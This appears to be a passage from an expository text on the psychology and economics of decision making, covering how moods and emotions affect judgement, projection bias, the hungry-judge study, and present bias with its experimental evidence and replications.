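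Schwarz and Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported less satisfaction on rainy days, but *Emotion and decision making* notes that the difference disappeared when the interviewer reminded them of the weather. If rain had made their lives worse, the reminder should have changed nothing. It seems to have given them another explanation for their mood, so they stopped treating the mood as evidence about their lives. They probably did not feel any better, since physical signs of a feeling can persist after a person has discounted it.

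The weather effect has not held up well. In *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (2013), Lucas and Lawless compared the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans with the local weather on the day they answered, and found no reliable link. This does not rule out that people read their moods as evidence, because ordinary weather may hardly change mood. But the best-known demonstration of the idea gives little indication of how much it matters in daily life.

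Knowing the source of a mood does not always keep it from skewing judgment. Some people overcorrect and judge in the opposite direction, and chronically anxious people keep relying on their mood even when its source is obvious. Västfjäll and colleagues expect mild moods to mislead people more than strong emotions do, because a furious person usually knows what made her furious. As her anger fades, she may forget its cause, and the vague bad mood that remains is easier to blame on whatever is in front of her.

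Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed a similar shortcut for integral feelings, called the *affect heuristic*. People attach good or bad feelings to familiar things, such as nuclear power or a favourite brand, and rely on those feelings instead of going through everything they know. They do this more when they are less able to deliberate. One sign of the shortcut is that people who think a technology is risky also tend to think it has few benefits. There is no general reason to expect riskier technologies to be less useful, since a society is more likely to put up with a dangerous technology if it is very useful.

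In an experiment that Finucane and colleagues published in 2000, people judged a technology's risks to be lower after being told that it had large benefits. The correlation between judged risk and judged benefit was −0.74, with a wide margin of error, from −0.92 to −0.30. A replication, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021), again found a strong negative relationship in two larger studies covering three technologies. The pattern looks reliable, but feelings may not be the only explanation. Someone who learns that a technology is very useful might reasonably infer that engineers have put more work into making it safe.

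### A kiss or fifty dollars

People who judge a prospect by how it feels may pay too little attention to how likely it is. Imagining a kiss feels much the same whether the chance of getting one is 1 per cent or 99. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50 in cash. The share who chose the kiss was 35 per cent when the prize was certain and 70 per cent when there was a 1 per cent chance of getting the chosen prize.

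Expected utility theory does not allow for this reversal. Suppose the utility of winning nothing is zero. If u(cash) > u(kiss), then 0.01 × u(cash) > 0.01 × u(kiss), so the person should choose cash in both cases. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological alternative, replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p), which lets people overreact to small chances. But if the weight depends only on the probability, it multiplies the value of both prizes equally and can't reverse the choice. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that the weight also depends on how much feeling the prize arouses.

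They found a similar pattern in what people said they would pay to avoid something unpleasant. The median price for avoiding a painful electric shock rose only from $7 to $10 when the chance of it rose from 1 to 99 per cent. With the same change in probability, the median price for avoiding a $20 penalty rose from $1 to $18.

The kiss result did not hold up when the Many Labs 2 project, led by Klein, repeated the choice with 7,218 participants in 2018. This time, 51 per cent chose the kiss when it was certain and 47 per cent when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. The original study was far smaller. If its two groups were equal in size, 14 of 20 people chose the kiss when it was unlikely, compared with 7 of 20 when it was certain. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Many Labs 2 as the only attempt to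 repeat the paper's findings. The project did not test the electric shocks, so that result is neither confirmed nor refuted.

Evidence is mixed for the related claim that feeling makes people less sensitive to amounts. According to FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, Feldman and Tam (2021) replicated the finding that people's responses to a gift of music books depended less on its monetary value than their responses to cash did, but the effect was very small.

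### Why fear and anger pull apart

Early theories grouped feelings by *valence*, meaning whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. They predicted that people in bad moods would be pessimistic about everything. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued in 2000 that this is too crude. An emotion such as fear involves an *appraisal*, a quick reading of what kind of situation one is in. They proposed that the appraisal persists and affects how the person reads the next situation, even if it is unrelated. The theory is called the *appraisal-tendency framework*. These are the appraisals on which fear and anger differ:

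| Appraisal | Anger | Fear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty about what will happen | High | Low |
| Sense that people, not circumstances, are in control | High | Low |
| Sense that others are responsible | High | Medium |
| Effort that seems necessary | Medium | High |
| Predicted effect on judgements of risk | Risks look smaller | Risks look larger |

Lerner and Keltner found that angry people were more optimistic about risks than fearful people, whether the emotion was part of their temperament or induced in an experiment. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and colleagues tested this on a nationally representative sample of Americans. Some read a real news story about the threat of anthrax, chosen to frighten them, and others read one about people celebrating the attacks, chosen to make them angry. The frightened readers saw more risk, including risks unrelated to terrorism.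 The angry readers saw less risk and supported harsher policies against suspected terrorists.

Happiness and anger have opposite valence, so a theory based only on valence would not group them, but both involve a feeling of certainty. Tiedens and Linton (2001) found in four studies that emotions high in certainty led people to rely more on stereotypes and on the expertise of the person trying to persuade them, and to pay less attention to the quality of the argument.

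Later results are less consistent. *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, a replication with 780 participants, supported the theory for people's overall optimism about risk, but not for their willingness to take risks or their judgements of negative events. It examined how prone people are to each emotion, so it provides little evidence about the effects of a passing fright. In a series of experiments with more than 1,900 participants, Alempaki found that priming people with a positive or negative experience had no systematic effect on how much risk they took. Still, the better people felt, the more risk they took, which is closer to what the older valence theories would predict. But these experiments concerned fear and general mood, so they do not test the claim about anger.

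An angry person can also make fairer decisions without calming down. In a 1998 experiment by Lerner and colleagues, anger had less effect on the punishments participants gave when they expected to justify their decisions to experts. These participants were just as angry as the others, but they paid more attention to the facts of the case. A person's emotional state alone is therefore not enough to predict her decision.

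### Sadness, disgust and a set of highlighter pens

Emotions may also change people's goals. According to the appraisal account, sadness comes from loss and makes people want to change their circumstances, while disgust makes them want to get rid of things and take in nothing new. Lerner, Small and Loewenstein (2004), in *Heart Strings and Purse Strings*, tested both ideas by asking people to price a set of highlighter pens.

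The experimenters recruited 199 people, mostly students, and presented the experiment as two unrelated studies. In the first, each participant watched a film clip of about four minutes showing the death of a boy's mentor, a man using a filthy toilet, or fish on the Great Barrier Reef. Those who saw the sad or disgusting clip then wrote about how they would feel in that situation. In the second, half the participants already had pens and chose 28 times between keeping them and trading them for cash, with amounts ranging from $0.50 to $14. The other half, who had no pens, chose between receiving the pens and receiving the same amounts of cash. The experimenters carried out one randomly selected choice for real, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

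People usually want more for something they own than they would give up to get it, which is called the *endowment effect*. After the neutral film, owners valued the pens at $4.80 on average and non-owners at $3.70. Disgust lowered both values and eliminated the gap. Sadness lowered the owners' value but raised the non-owners' value, so non-owners valued the pens more than owners did. No participant guessed that the experimenters were testing whether the film affected their prices.

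The reversal is stranger than a lower price would be, because it could expose someone to a money pump. Suppose one sad person set the same prices as both groups, and would pay as much for the pens as the cash she would forgo to receive them. A dealer could buy her pens, sell them back to her for more, and repeat this while she stayed sad. The ordinary endowment effect prevents this, because a person who asks more for a thing than she would pay for it does not lose money by trading it back and forth. But different people set the two prices in the experiment, so nobody made both trades.

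The findings on sadness have held up better than those on disgust. Lerner and colleagues replicated the result for selling prices in a second study. Cryder, Lerner and colleagues (2008), in *Misery is not Miserly*, followed up the effect on buying and traced it to sad people who were focused on themselves. But the supplement to a later replication, also titled *Heart Strings and Purse Strings*, reports no effect of disgust on prices. In that replication, disgust correlated with a wish to change one's circumstances about as strongly as sadness did (0.51 and 0.48). This might explain why disgust didn't affect the prices non-owners set, since a wish for change should raise those prices and a wish to avoid new things should lower them. It doesn't explain why disgust had no effect on owners, because both wishes should make them sell for less.

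Disgust does seem to affect other choices. In a 2012 study by Han and colleagues, disgusted participants were more likely than others to swap a box of unspecified office supplies for a similar one. Disgust led participants to get rid of what they owned even when the experimenters had warned them about this effect. Knowing the cause of a feeling therefore seems to help people more when they misread a mood as evidence than when an emotion has activated a goal.

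### Urges that crowd out other aims

In *Out of Control* (1996), the economist George Loewenstein described a stronger effect, in which hunger, thirst, pain, sexual desire, drug craving and strong emotions draw attention to whatever would relieve them and, as they intensify, push out almost every other goal. People are in a *hot state* when they have such a feeling and a *cold state* when they don't. In the most extreme cases people hardly choose at all, as when drivers fall asleep at the wheel.

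Simon thought such interruptions were mostly useful, but Loewenstein claims that people in a hot state often go further than the need justifies and knowingly act against their own interest. A smoker who reaches for a cigarette may have no false beliefs about smoking, so facts that would correct a misread mood may have no effect on a craving. Waiting would help, because the feeling usually passes, but *Emotion and decision making* points out that emotions exist largely to make people act at once. Few people who found their spouse in another person's arms could wait before reacting, even though it would be wise.

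It is hard to tell from a single choice whether an urge had too much influence. Food is worth more to a hungry person, as water was to the thirsty runner, so paying extra for it can be rational. There is a better case for calling the choice a mistake if, to get the food, she gives up something she valued more than the food both before she was hungry and after she has eaten. But Hume could still reply that she simply wanted the food more at the time.

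### One model for all of these effects

Lerner and Dorison divide theories of emotion and choice into those that rely mainly on valence and those that treat it as one factor among several. They then review the *emotion-imbued choice model*, which *Emotion and decision making* introduced in 2015 and which is meant to unify the field. The model starts from the ordinary calculation of expected utility and also accounts for delays and for a person's attitude to risk and waiting.

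The model adds emotions in two places. *Predicted* emotions help determine the utilities, because a person judges an outcome partly by imagining how it would feel. She therefore *constructs* her preferences when she has to choose, instead of looking them up in a fixed list. *Current* emotions, which she feels while deciding, can come from her temperament, features of the options, imagining the outcomes, the difficulty of the decision, or something unrelated. They affect which considerations she notices, how carefully she thinks, what she is trying to achieve, and even how she expects the outcomes to feel.

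A patient who has just received a parking fine is deciding whether to have an operation. She expects to feel relieved if the operation succeeds, which counts in favour of having it. Thinking about the surgery frightens her, and the fear may make the risks look larger, while her anger about the fine may make them look smaller. A chronically anxious patient would start with more fear before hearing about the operation. A patient may therefore give different answers on two days even if the surgeon quotes the same success rate.

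The model has no equations, so it can't be used to calculate how much fear would outweigh a given amount of anger. It includes so many possible influences that it can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. It becomes testable only when a more specific theory, such as the appraisal account, predicts which way an emotion will push a particular judgement. The model covers only a single choice between fixed options, and leaves out what happens after the person chooses.

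### Decisions that outlast the anger behind them

A brief feeling can affect a person's choices after it has passed. A person who does not notice that anger influenced a decision may later treat that decision as evidence of what she values. Andrade and Ariely tested this in *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making* (2009), using a series of bargaining games with 110 students.

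In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, they each get their share, and if she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The students first watched a film clip that made them angry or happy, and then received an unfair offer. After a neutral task to let the feeling fade, they switched roles and proposed a split in a new ultimatum game. Finally, they proposed a split in a *dictator game*, in which the other player must accept any offer.

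Switching roles separates the effect of the anger from the effect of the earlier decision. Students who were still angry would be expected to make meaner offers, but a student who had rejected an unfair offer might conclude that she cares about fairness and so make a more generous one. As Andrade and Ariely predicted, the students who had been angry made fairer offers than those who had been happy.

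They might also have been generous because they feared rejection. People tend to assume that others would behave as they do, so a student who had rejected a low offer might expect her partner to reject one too. In the dictator game the partner cannot refuse, yet the students who had been angry still kept less for themselves, about $7 on average compared with $8 for those who had been happy. This suggests that they were acting consistently with their earlier choice, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Overall they earned $12.50, compared with $14.30 for the happy group.

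Other studies offer uneven support. *Emotion and economic decision in the ultimatum game*, which also used film clips, found that people in a negative state such as anger rejected more unfair offers than people in a positive one. That supports the first step, but the evidence for fairer offers afterwards comes mainly from the experiment with 110 students. In a 2014 study by Gneezy and Imas, the effect of anger on decisions vanished after a ten-minute delay. This is compatible with the 110-student experiment if a feeling has a lasting effect only when it influences a decision or judgement before it fades. Consistent with this, Pocheptsova and Novemsky found in 2008 that a mood affected later choices only when people had evaluated the item while still in the mood.

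If this is right, a person's current feelings are not enough to explain her current choices. A student who makes a generous offer while calm may be following a rule she took from an earlier choice she made in anger.

### Shopping for a hungrier self

People often choose in one state for a time when they will be in another. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin proposed that they usually get the direction of the change right but underestimate its size. A person who has just eaten knows that she will want food more this evening, but not how much more. The formula for this *projection bias* is

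predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state,

where α is a number from 0 to 1. At 0 she predicts perfectly, and at 1 she assumes that she will want exactly what she wants now.

Suppose a meal has a utility of 10 when a shopper is hungry and 2 when she is sated, and that α is 0.4. If she is sated while shopping for an evening when she will be hungry, she predicts

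0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8.

If spending the same money on something else would give her a utility of 8, she doesn't buy the meal and regrets it that evening. If she is hungry when she shops but will be full when she eats, she predicts a utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 for a meal that will give her only 2, so she may buy too much.

Her tastes are stable in this example, but her present hunger, unlike the runner's thirst, will be irrelevant by the time she eats. Two shoppers with the same tastes and evening plans may therefore fill their baskets differently because only one of them has had lunch.

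Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested this with about 200 office workers in Amsterdam. The workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch or in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. The researchers also asked them to choose at one of these two times. The options included healthy snacks such as fruit and unhealthy ones such as chocolate bars. These are the percentages who chose an unhealthy snack:

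| State when choosing | Expected to be hungry on delivery | Expected to be sated on delivery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Sated | 56% | 26% |

Future hunger raised the share choosing an unhealthy snack by an average of 33 percentage points, which is reasonable, since people may want something more filling when they are hungry. Present hunger raised it by 19 points, which is harder to defend, because a person's hunger today should not affect what she wants next week. If the share rises linearly with predicted utility, α is 19 ÷ (33 + 19), or about 0.37. This estimate is rough, and some of the measured effect of hunger may come from other differences between the late afternoon and the time after lunch, such as how tired people are.

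### Cold days and convertible cars

Because buyers do not control the weather, researchers can use it to look for the same mistake in real purchases. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang studied more than two million orders for weather-related clothing and equipment. If cold weather makes people overestimate how much they will want a warm coat, some should change their minds when the coat arrives. Conlin and colleagues found that buyers were 3.95 per cent more likely to return a cold-weather item when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (17°C) lower. This increase is relative: if 100 in every 1,000 buyers would otherwise have returned the item, about 104 would do so.

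The effect is small, but a return is better evidence of a mistake than a purchase is. Someone who buys a coat on a cold day may have discovered that she needs one, in which case she should be less likely to return it. Another possible explanation is that cold days attract less committed customers, who would return more items even if they predicted their own wants perfectly.

*The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 40 million car sales. When the temperature was 20°F (11°C) above normal, convertibles' share of sales rose by about 8.5 per cent in relative terms. A snowstorm of about 10 inches (25 cm) raised the share of four-wheel-drive vehicles by about 6 per cent over the next two or three weeks. People keep cars for years, and one warm week is almost no help in predicting the weather they will be driving in.

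Busse and colleagues found that none of the ordinary explanations they considered could fully account for the results, but they could not determine which psychological mechanism was responsible. The buyers may have projected their present wants into the future, or the sunshine may just have drawn their attention to convertibles. In the second case, a buyer might correctly predict how much she would enjoy a convertible in every season and still choose one because she was thinking about summer.

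### The hungry judges

The most famous field study on the subject, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), reported a far larger effect. It covered 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of each session and nearly none by the end. Danziger and colleagues suggested that a long run of decisions tires judges, who then choose the easier option of refusing. They could not tell whether food or rest restored the rate after a break, and they did not measure hunger or mood.

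If the break caused the change, a prisoner's freedom depended largely on when the judge had last eaten or rested. But this holds only if the cases late in a session were similar to the early ones, and people with some knowledge of the cases influenced the order of the hearings. The study of clothing catalogue customers does not have this problem, because nobody controls the weather.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard made this objection in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011). They reported that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last among those from their prison. About 15 per cent of these prisoners won parole, compared with about 35 per cent of those with a lawyer. The success rate would therefore fall during a session even if the judges were never hungry or tired. Danziger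 and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took legal representation into account. This answers part of the objection, but they could adjust only for the differences between cases that they had measured.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that sensible planning could produce much the same decline in favourable rulings. These rulings took about seven minutes, compared with five for refusals. A judge with six minutes left before lunch might therefore hear the next case if it looks simple, and so will probably end in a refusal, but take her break first if it looks complicated. The last case before the break is then nearly always a refusal, and the first case after it is more likely to succeed. In Glöckner's simulation, a rational judge who planned ahead only in this way produced a decline similar in size to the one that Danziger and colleagues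 had reported.

The simulation does not prove that the judges planned in this way, or that hunger and fatigue had no effect. Glöckner concluded that the original study overestimated the effect. The effect's size was already a reason for doubt, since large changes in the weather changed car sales and catalogue returns by only a few per cent. If the boards had heard cases in random order and fixed the number before each break, neither some prisoners' lack of a lawyer nor the judges' planning could have produced the pattern.

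## Why do priorities reverse as an event draws near?

People can change their minds as an event draws near, even when nothing else has changed, such as the weather or how hungry they are. In March, someone might plan to start a dull report on the first of April, then put it off when the day comes, although she always knew how dull it would be. Projection bias makes people misjudge what they will want, but even someone who predicts her wants perfectly can reverse her ranking of two outcomes as they get closer.

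### The one kind of discounting that keeps a plan stable

People *discount* the future when they give an outcome less weight the later it comes. A *discount function* D(t) is the share of its utility that an outcome keeps when it is t days away, so D(0) = 1. Economists usually assume *exponential* discounting, in which D(t) = δᵗ. The discount factor δ is at most 1, and a lower δ means more impatience.

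Suppose δ is 0.9 a day and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. A person offered 100 dollars now or 110 tomorrow takes the 100, because the 110 is worth only 99 to her today. If both payments are thirty days further off, they are worth about 4.24 and 4.20, and she still prefers the 100. She is extremely impatient, since a payment a month away loses 96 per cent of its value, but she never changes her plan.

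If a person uses the same discount function every day, only the exponential kind guarantees this. For her ranking to survive as time passes, the weight of a reward t + 1 days away, relative to one t days away, must be the same as it will be once the nearer reward arrives. In symbols,

D(t + 1) / D(t) = D(1) / D(0) = D(1).

So D(2) is D(1) squared, D(3) is D(1) cubed, and in general D(t) is D(1) to the power t, which is exponential discounting with δ = D(1).

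Many psychologists instead use *hyperbolic* discounting, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. With k = 0.2 and t in days, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth about 92 dollars now, so a person takes 100 dollars today instead. When the earlier payment is thirty days away, the 100 dollars is worth about 14.3 and the 110 about 15.3, so she prefers the 110. The two are worth the same to her five days before the earlier payment, and after that she prefers the 100.

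### Extra weight on today

Economists more often use a simpler formula, which goes back to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and which Laibson popularised in 1997. It adds one number, β, to exponential discounting:

total value = u(x₀) + β × [δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + δ³u(x₃) + …],

where x₀ is what the person gets now and x₁, x₂ and so on are what she gets after one period, two periods and so on. Everything later than now is multiplied by β, as well as by δ for each period of delay. *Present bias* means that β is below 1. If β is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting.

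With β = 0.7 and δ = 1, the two payments compare like this:

| When she chooses | The $100 counts as | The $110 a day later counts as | She picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thirty days ahead | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 110 = 77 | $110 |
| When the $100 is available | 100 | 0.7 × 110 = 77 | $100 |

While both payments are in the future, β reduces their values by the same proportion and doesn't affect their ranking. It can affect the ranking only once one of them is available immediately. This person therefore keeps to her plan until that moment, whereas the hyperbolic discounter abandons it days earlier.

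A dealer could profit from her change of preference. If she starts with a claim to the 100 dollars, she will pay a dollar thirty days ahead to exchange it for the claim to 110. On the day the 100 dollars is due, she will pay another dollar to change back, leaving her with her original claim and two dollars less.

### Procrastinators who see it coming

A person with present bias may or may not know that she has it. A *naive* agent expects to follow her plans, as if her β would be 1 from tomorrow on. A *sophisticated* agent knows that she will be as biased tomorrow as she is today.

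Suppose both must finish a report by Thursday, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. The effort required rises from 10 units on Monday to 12 on Tuesday, 15 on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday, because the notes get harder to reconstruct.

| Day | Cost of doing it that day | Naive agent's expected cost of waiting | Sophisticated agent's expected cost of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 10 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, so she waits | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, so she waits |
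| Tuesday | 12 | 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, so she waits | 0.7 × 20 = 14, so she does it |
| Wednesday | 15 | 0.7 × 20 = 14, so she waits | (finished) |
| Thursday | 20 | Deadline, so she does it | (finished) |

Each day the naive agent intends to write the report the next day, and she ends up writing it when the task is twice as burdensome as it was on Monday. The sophisticated agent realises on Tuesday that if she waits, she will wait again on Wednesday, so she writes the report that day.

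On Sunday both would like to do the work on Monday. The naive agent expects to do so and sees nothing to fix. The sophisticated agent knows that she will put it off until Tuesday, which from Sunday counts as a cost of 8.4 instead of 7. She would therefore pay up to 1.4 units on Sunday for something that forced her to work on Monday. An arrangement of this kind, which makes it costly or impossible to abandon a plan later, is a *commitment device*. (Whether Sunday's plan has a better claim to be what she really wants is a separate question.)

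Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested a commitment device with smokers in the Philippines. Smokers could put their own money into an account for six months and would lose it if they then failed a nicotine test. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, reports that 11 per cent accepted. Smokers offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not. If the offer did not affect those who declined it, it raised the pass rate among those who accepted by about 27 points. The device seems to have worked well for a small minority. Take-up was higher in a workplace trial by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, in which 35 per cent chose a pay scheme that committed them.

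Most people who are offered commitment turn it down, though. Some may have no present bias, and others may be naive about it. Commitment also removes the freedom to respond to a sick child or a better offer. The economists Breig, Gibson and Shrader suggest optimism as another reason. In their experiment, people's responses to information about their own past choices ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency, but were compatible with optimistic beliefs. An optimist who thinks she will find the time has no reason to bind herself. Breig and colleagues suggest showing people their own record, which might help an optimist without taking away any options.

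Researchers can find out who is naive by asking people to predict their later choices and comparing the predictions with what they choose. Cerrone et al. (2026) point out that some of these studies assume people are as present-biased about work as they are about money, and equally aware of the bias in both. The evidence makes that assumption hard to defend.

### Work is harder to postpone on paper than on the day

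Money is awkward to use in tests of impatience because people can save what they receive today, and can often borrow if they want to spend before a payment arrives. So someone who longs for a treat this afternoon may still sensibly choose the larger, later payment. An hour of tedious work is different because she has to go through it when it comes.

*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) compared the two directly. Its main analysis covers 80 people from a Berkeley subject pool who took part for seven weeks. They copied rows of blurred Greek letters and completed lines in Tetris, with each task taking a little under a minute. In the first week, participants divided tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week, when the work was about to start, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. A random draw then determined which decision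 they carried out. Everyone who finished received the same 100 dollars at the end, so pay could not influence when they chose to work.

Participants also did ten tasks of each type before every decision. Otherwise they might have made their plans while fresh and revised them while tired, and projection bias could have looked like present bias.

On average, participants planned to do 26.6 tasks in the second week but chose only 24.1 when the time came, about 9 per cent fewer. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β at 0.89 for work. For cash, paid on the spot, they estimated it at between 0.97 and 0.99 depending on which choices they included, and the higher estimate was statistically indistinguishable from 1.

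To see what a β of 0.89 means, take someone who has to complete 50 tasks over two weeks, on top of the ten compulsory ones each week. Tasks get more tiring as they mount up, and the estimates put the cost of e chosen tasks in one week at (e + 10) to the power 1.59. Planning ahead, she splits the work into 25 and 25. On the day she minimises

(e₁ + 10)^1.59 + 0.89 × (e₂ + 10)^1.59, where e₁ + e₂ = 50,

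and leaves herself about 21.5 tasks now and 28.5 next week.

Participants varied a good deal around the averages. The researchers classified 56 per cent as present-biased about work and 29 per cent as biased the other way, choosing more work on the day than they had planned. The correlation between a person's β for work and her β for cash was −0.05, practically zero, so a single number for how impatient someone is would have predicted very little.

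Later in the experiment, participants could commit to their earlier plan by making it likely to count instead of their revision. When commitment was free, 59 per cent chose it, but only 9 per cent did so when it cost 25 cents. This drop partly reflects the low stakes, since the average participant was shifting only about two minutes of work by a week. Those who chose commitment had earlier cut their planned work by 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for the others, a gap we would not expect if participants had chosen at random because they didn't care. The published version, *Working over Time* (2015), draws the same conclusions about work, money and commitment.

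The difference between work and money also appears across studies. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles in which people divided rewards or tasks between dates. In the analysis that allowed for differences between studies, the average β was 0.95 overall, 0.98 for money and 0.88 for effort.

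The average β for money is too high to produce the reversal in the usual example. Cash makes the reversal easiest to explain, but researchers find less of it with cash than with other rewards or tasks. Someone will take 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow only if β is below 100/110, or about 0.91. At the average for money, the 110 dollars counts as about 107, so she waits. At the average for effort, the same reward would count as about 97, so she would take the 100 dollars now.

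Even these estimates may be too dramatic. If researchers or journals prefer results that show present bias, imprecise studies that happen to find the opposite will tend to go unpublished, and the imprecise studies that remain will have unusually low values of β. Imai and colleagues looked for this by fitting a line,

reported β = a + b × (standard error),

where a is the value one would expect from a perfectly precise study. For effort, a was 0.993, which leaves no clear present bias at all. Two other methods of correction gave 0.90 and 0.93. They had only 24 estimates for effort, from nine studies, so it is hard to choose between the methods. The abstract of the published version, *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (2021), describes the selective reporting as modest and says that correcting for it weakens the effect of reward type. A modest present bias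 about work still seems to me too strong a conclusion to rest on one average, but the commitment choices at Berkeley are independent evidence for it.

### When a change of mind is not a lapse

In most experiments on money, researchers ask all their questions on one day. Someone who takes 100 dollars now over 110 next week, but prefers 110 in five weeks to 100 in four, looks present-biased. But she hasn't changed her mind, because the two choices involve different pairs of payments. To find out whether she is inconsistent, a researcher has to return in four weeks and offer her the second choice again.

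Halevy did this with students at the University of British Columbia, who attended a weekly class anyway and so could collect money without a special trip. He looked for the smallest later payment that would persuade each student to wait a week instead of taking 100 dollars. He obtained three amounts:

- *Now*: in week 0, for waiting from week 0 to week 1.
- *Plan*: in week 0, for waiting from week 4 to week 5.
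- *Later*: in week 4, for waiting from week 4 to week 5.

A student's preferences are *stationary* if now = plan, *time invariant* if now = later, and *time consistent* if plan = later. If any two of these hold, so does the third. A reversal found on a single day therefore proves inconsistency only if the student would answer the "now" question the same way a month later. Most researchers had assumed that the student would.

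The 117 students in the main experiment divided as follows:

| Pattern | Students |
| --- | --- |
| All three amounts equal | 41 |
| Now = later, but plan differs | 12 |
| Now = plan, but later differs | 25 |
| Plan = later, but now differs | 15 |
| All three amounts differ | 24 |

Present bias with a fixed β predicts that people are equally patient now and later, but plan to be more patient than they are at either time. Only three students fitted that pattern. Another 25 looked consistent in week 0 but later departed from their plans, which a one-day experiment would have missed. A further 15 would have looked inconsistent in week 0, but they did what they had planned.

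This test is strict, since changing an answer by a single dollar puts a student in another row. Allowing differences of a dollar raises the share of time-consistent students from 48 per cent to about 60 per cent. Of the 61 who were inconsistent under the strict test, 37 became less patient than they had planned and 24 more patient, a split that chance could plausibly produce.

Some students who abandoned their plans may have run out of cash. Halevy notes that 25 students took the immediate payment every time in week 0 or in week 4, and that only four of them gave the same answers in both weeks. A student might plan to wait for 110 dollars and then take 100 because the rent is due. She has changed her choice for the same kind of reason as the thirsty runner, and there may be nothing wrong with her preferences.

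The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that stationarity has no intuitive appeal. In its example, a person's preferences about wine violate stationarity, but she and her future self agree about whether she should have wine on day 10. A person can therefore want different things at different distances in time without disagreeing with her future self.

### Doubt about the later payment

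The 15 students who looked inconsistent but kept to their plans may have had good reason to prefer immediate money, since a promised payment might never arrive. Doubt about the promise can look exactly like present bias.

Suppose someone has no present bias and does not discount future payments, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the payer is a fraud who will never make a later payment. She values 110 dollars tomorrow at 0.7 × 110 = 77, so she takes 100 today. For payments in thirty and thirty-one days, she values the 100 at 70 and the 110 at 77, so she prefers the 110. These are the same values as for the person with β = 0.7.

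The person who doubts the payer and the present-biased person can choose differently on day 30. If the payer turns up with the money and the doubter takes this as proof that he is honest, she waits a day for the 110 as planned, while the present-biased person takes the 100. A steady risk would not produce a reversal either, because a 10 per cent chance of the payment falling through for each day of delay gives exponential discounting with δ = 0.9. But Sozou showed in 1998 that if a person does not know how large the daily risk is, averaging over the possibilities can give the hyperbolic formula.

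Some evidence suggests that doubts about being paid affect the results of experiments with money. According to Augenblick and colleagues, several studies that carefully controlled how reliable payments were, and how much trouble they were to collect, found almost no inconsistency on average. Halevy split his main experiment into two waves. The second wave started a week after the first, and its students saw some first-wave classmates being paid that week. In the second wave, 68 per cent of students with stationary answers were time consistent, compared with 27 per cent of those without. In the first wave, the figures were 52 and 33 per cent. Watching others get paid may have removed doubts that made consistent people look inconsistent, though the average answers in the two waves did not differ reliably.

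Doubt is a less convincing explanation for why the Berkeley participants chose less work on the day than they had planned, because a risk they had foreseen would have affected their plans too. Halevy's objection to that experiment is that people made their plans in a laboratory but revised them online, so the setting changed along with the date.

People also favour certainty more than a careful weighing of risks can justify. Augenblick and colleagues describe an experiment by Andreoni and Sprenger in which people preferred a certain early payment to a later one with an 80 per cent chance of arriving. When the chances fell to 50 per cent for the early payment and 40 per cent for the later one, people became more patient. The later payment was four-fifths as likely as the early one in both cases, so under the independence condition for gambles, the change should have made no difference.

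Reddinger (2025) tested whether an option is especially tempting when it is both immediate and certain. Workers divided about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days in advance and once when the work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the consequence was certain. In the Berkeley experiment, each choice made on the day had only a 9 per cent chance of taking effect. If Reddinger is right, experiments that use a random draw, including the Berkeley one, may understate how much people favour the present when they know their choice will count.

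### How much of it is feeling?

Loewenstein's account of hot states offers a natural explanation for present bias, since only a reward within reach arouses an urge. If urges are responsible, present bias should vary with the person's state and weaken as soon as the reward is out of reach, whereas β is a fixed number.

Imai and colleagues report some support for the second prediction. In a 2018 experiment by Augenblick, postponing the "immediate" outcome by a few hours greatly reduced present bias. Across studies of money, present bias was also stronger when participants received the immediate payment by the end of the session than later that day. Waiting a few hours adds little risk of not being paid, so the bias looks more like an urge than a calculation about risk, although even a short wait requires participants to trust that they will be paid.

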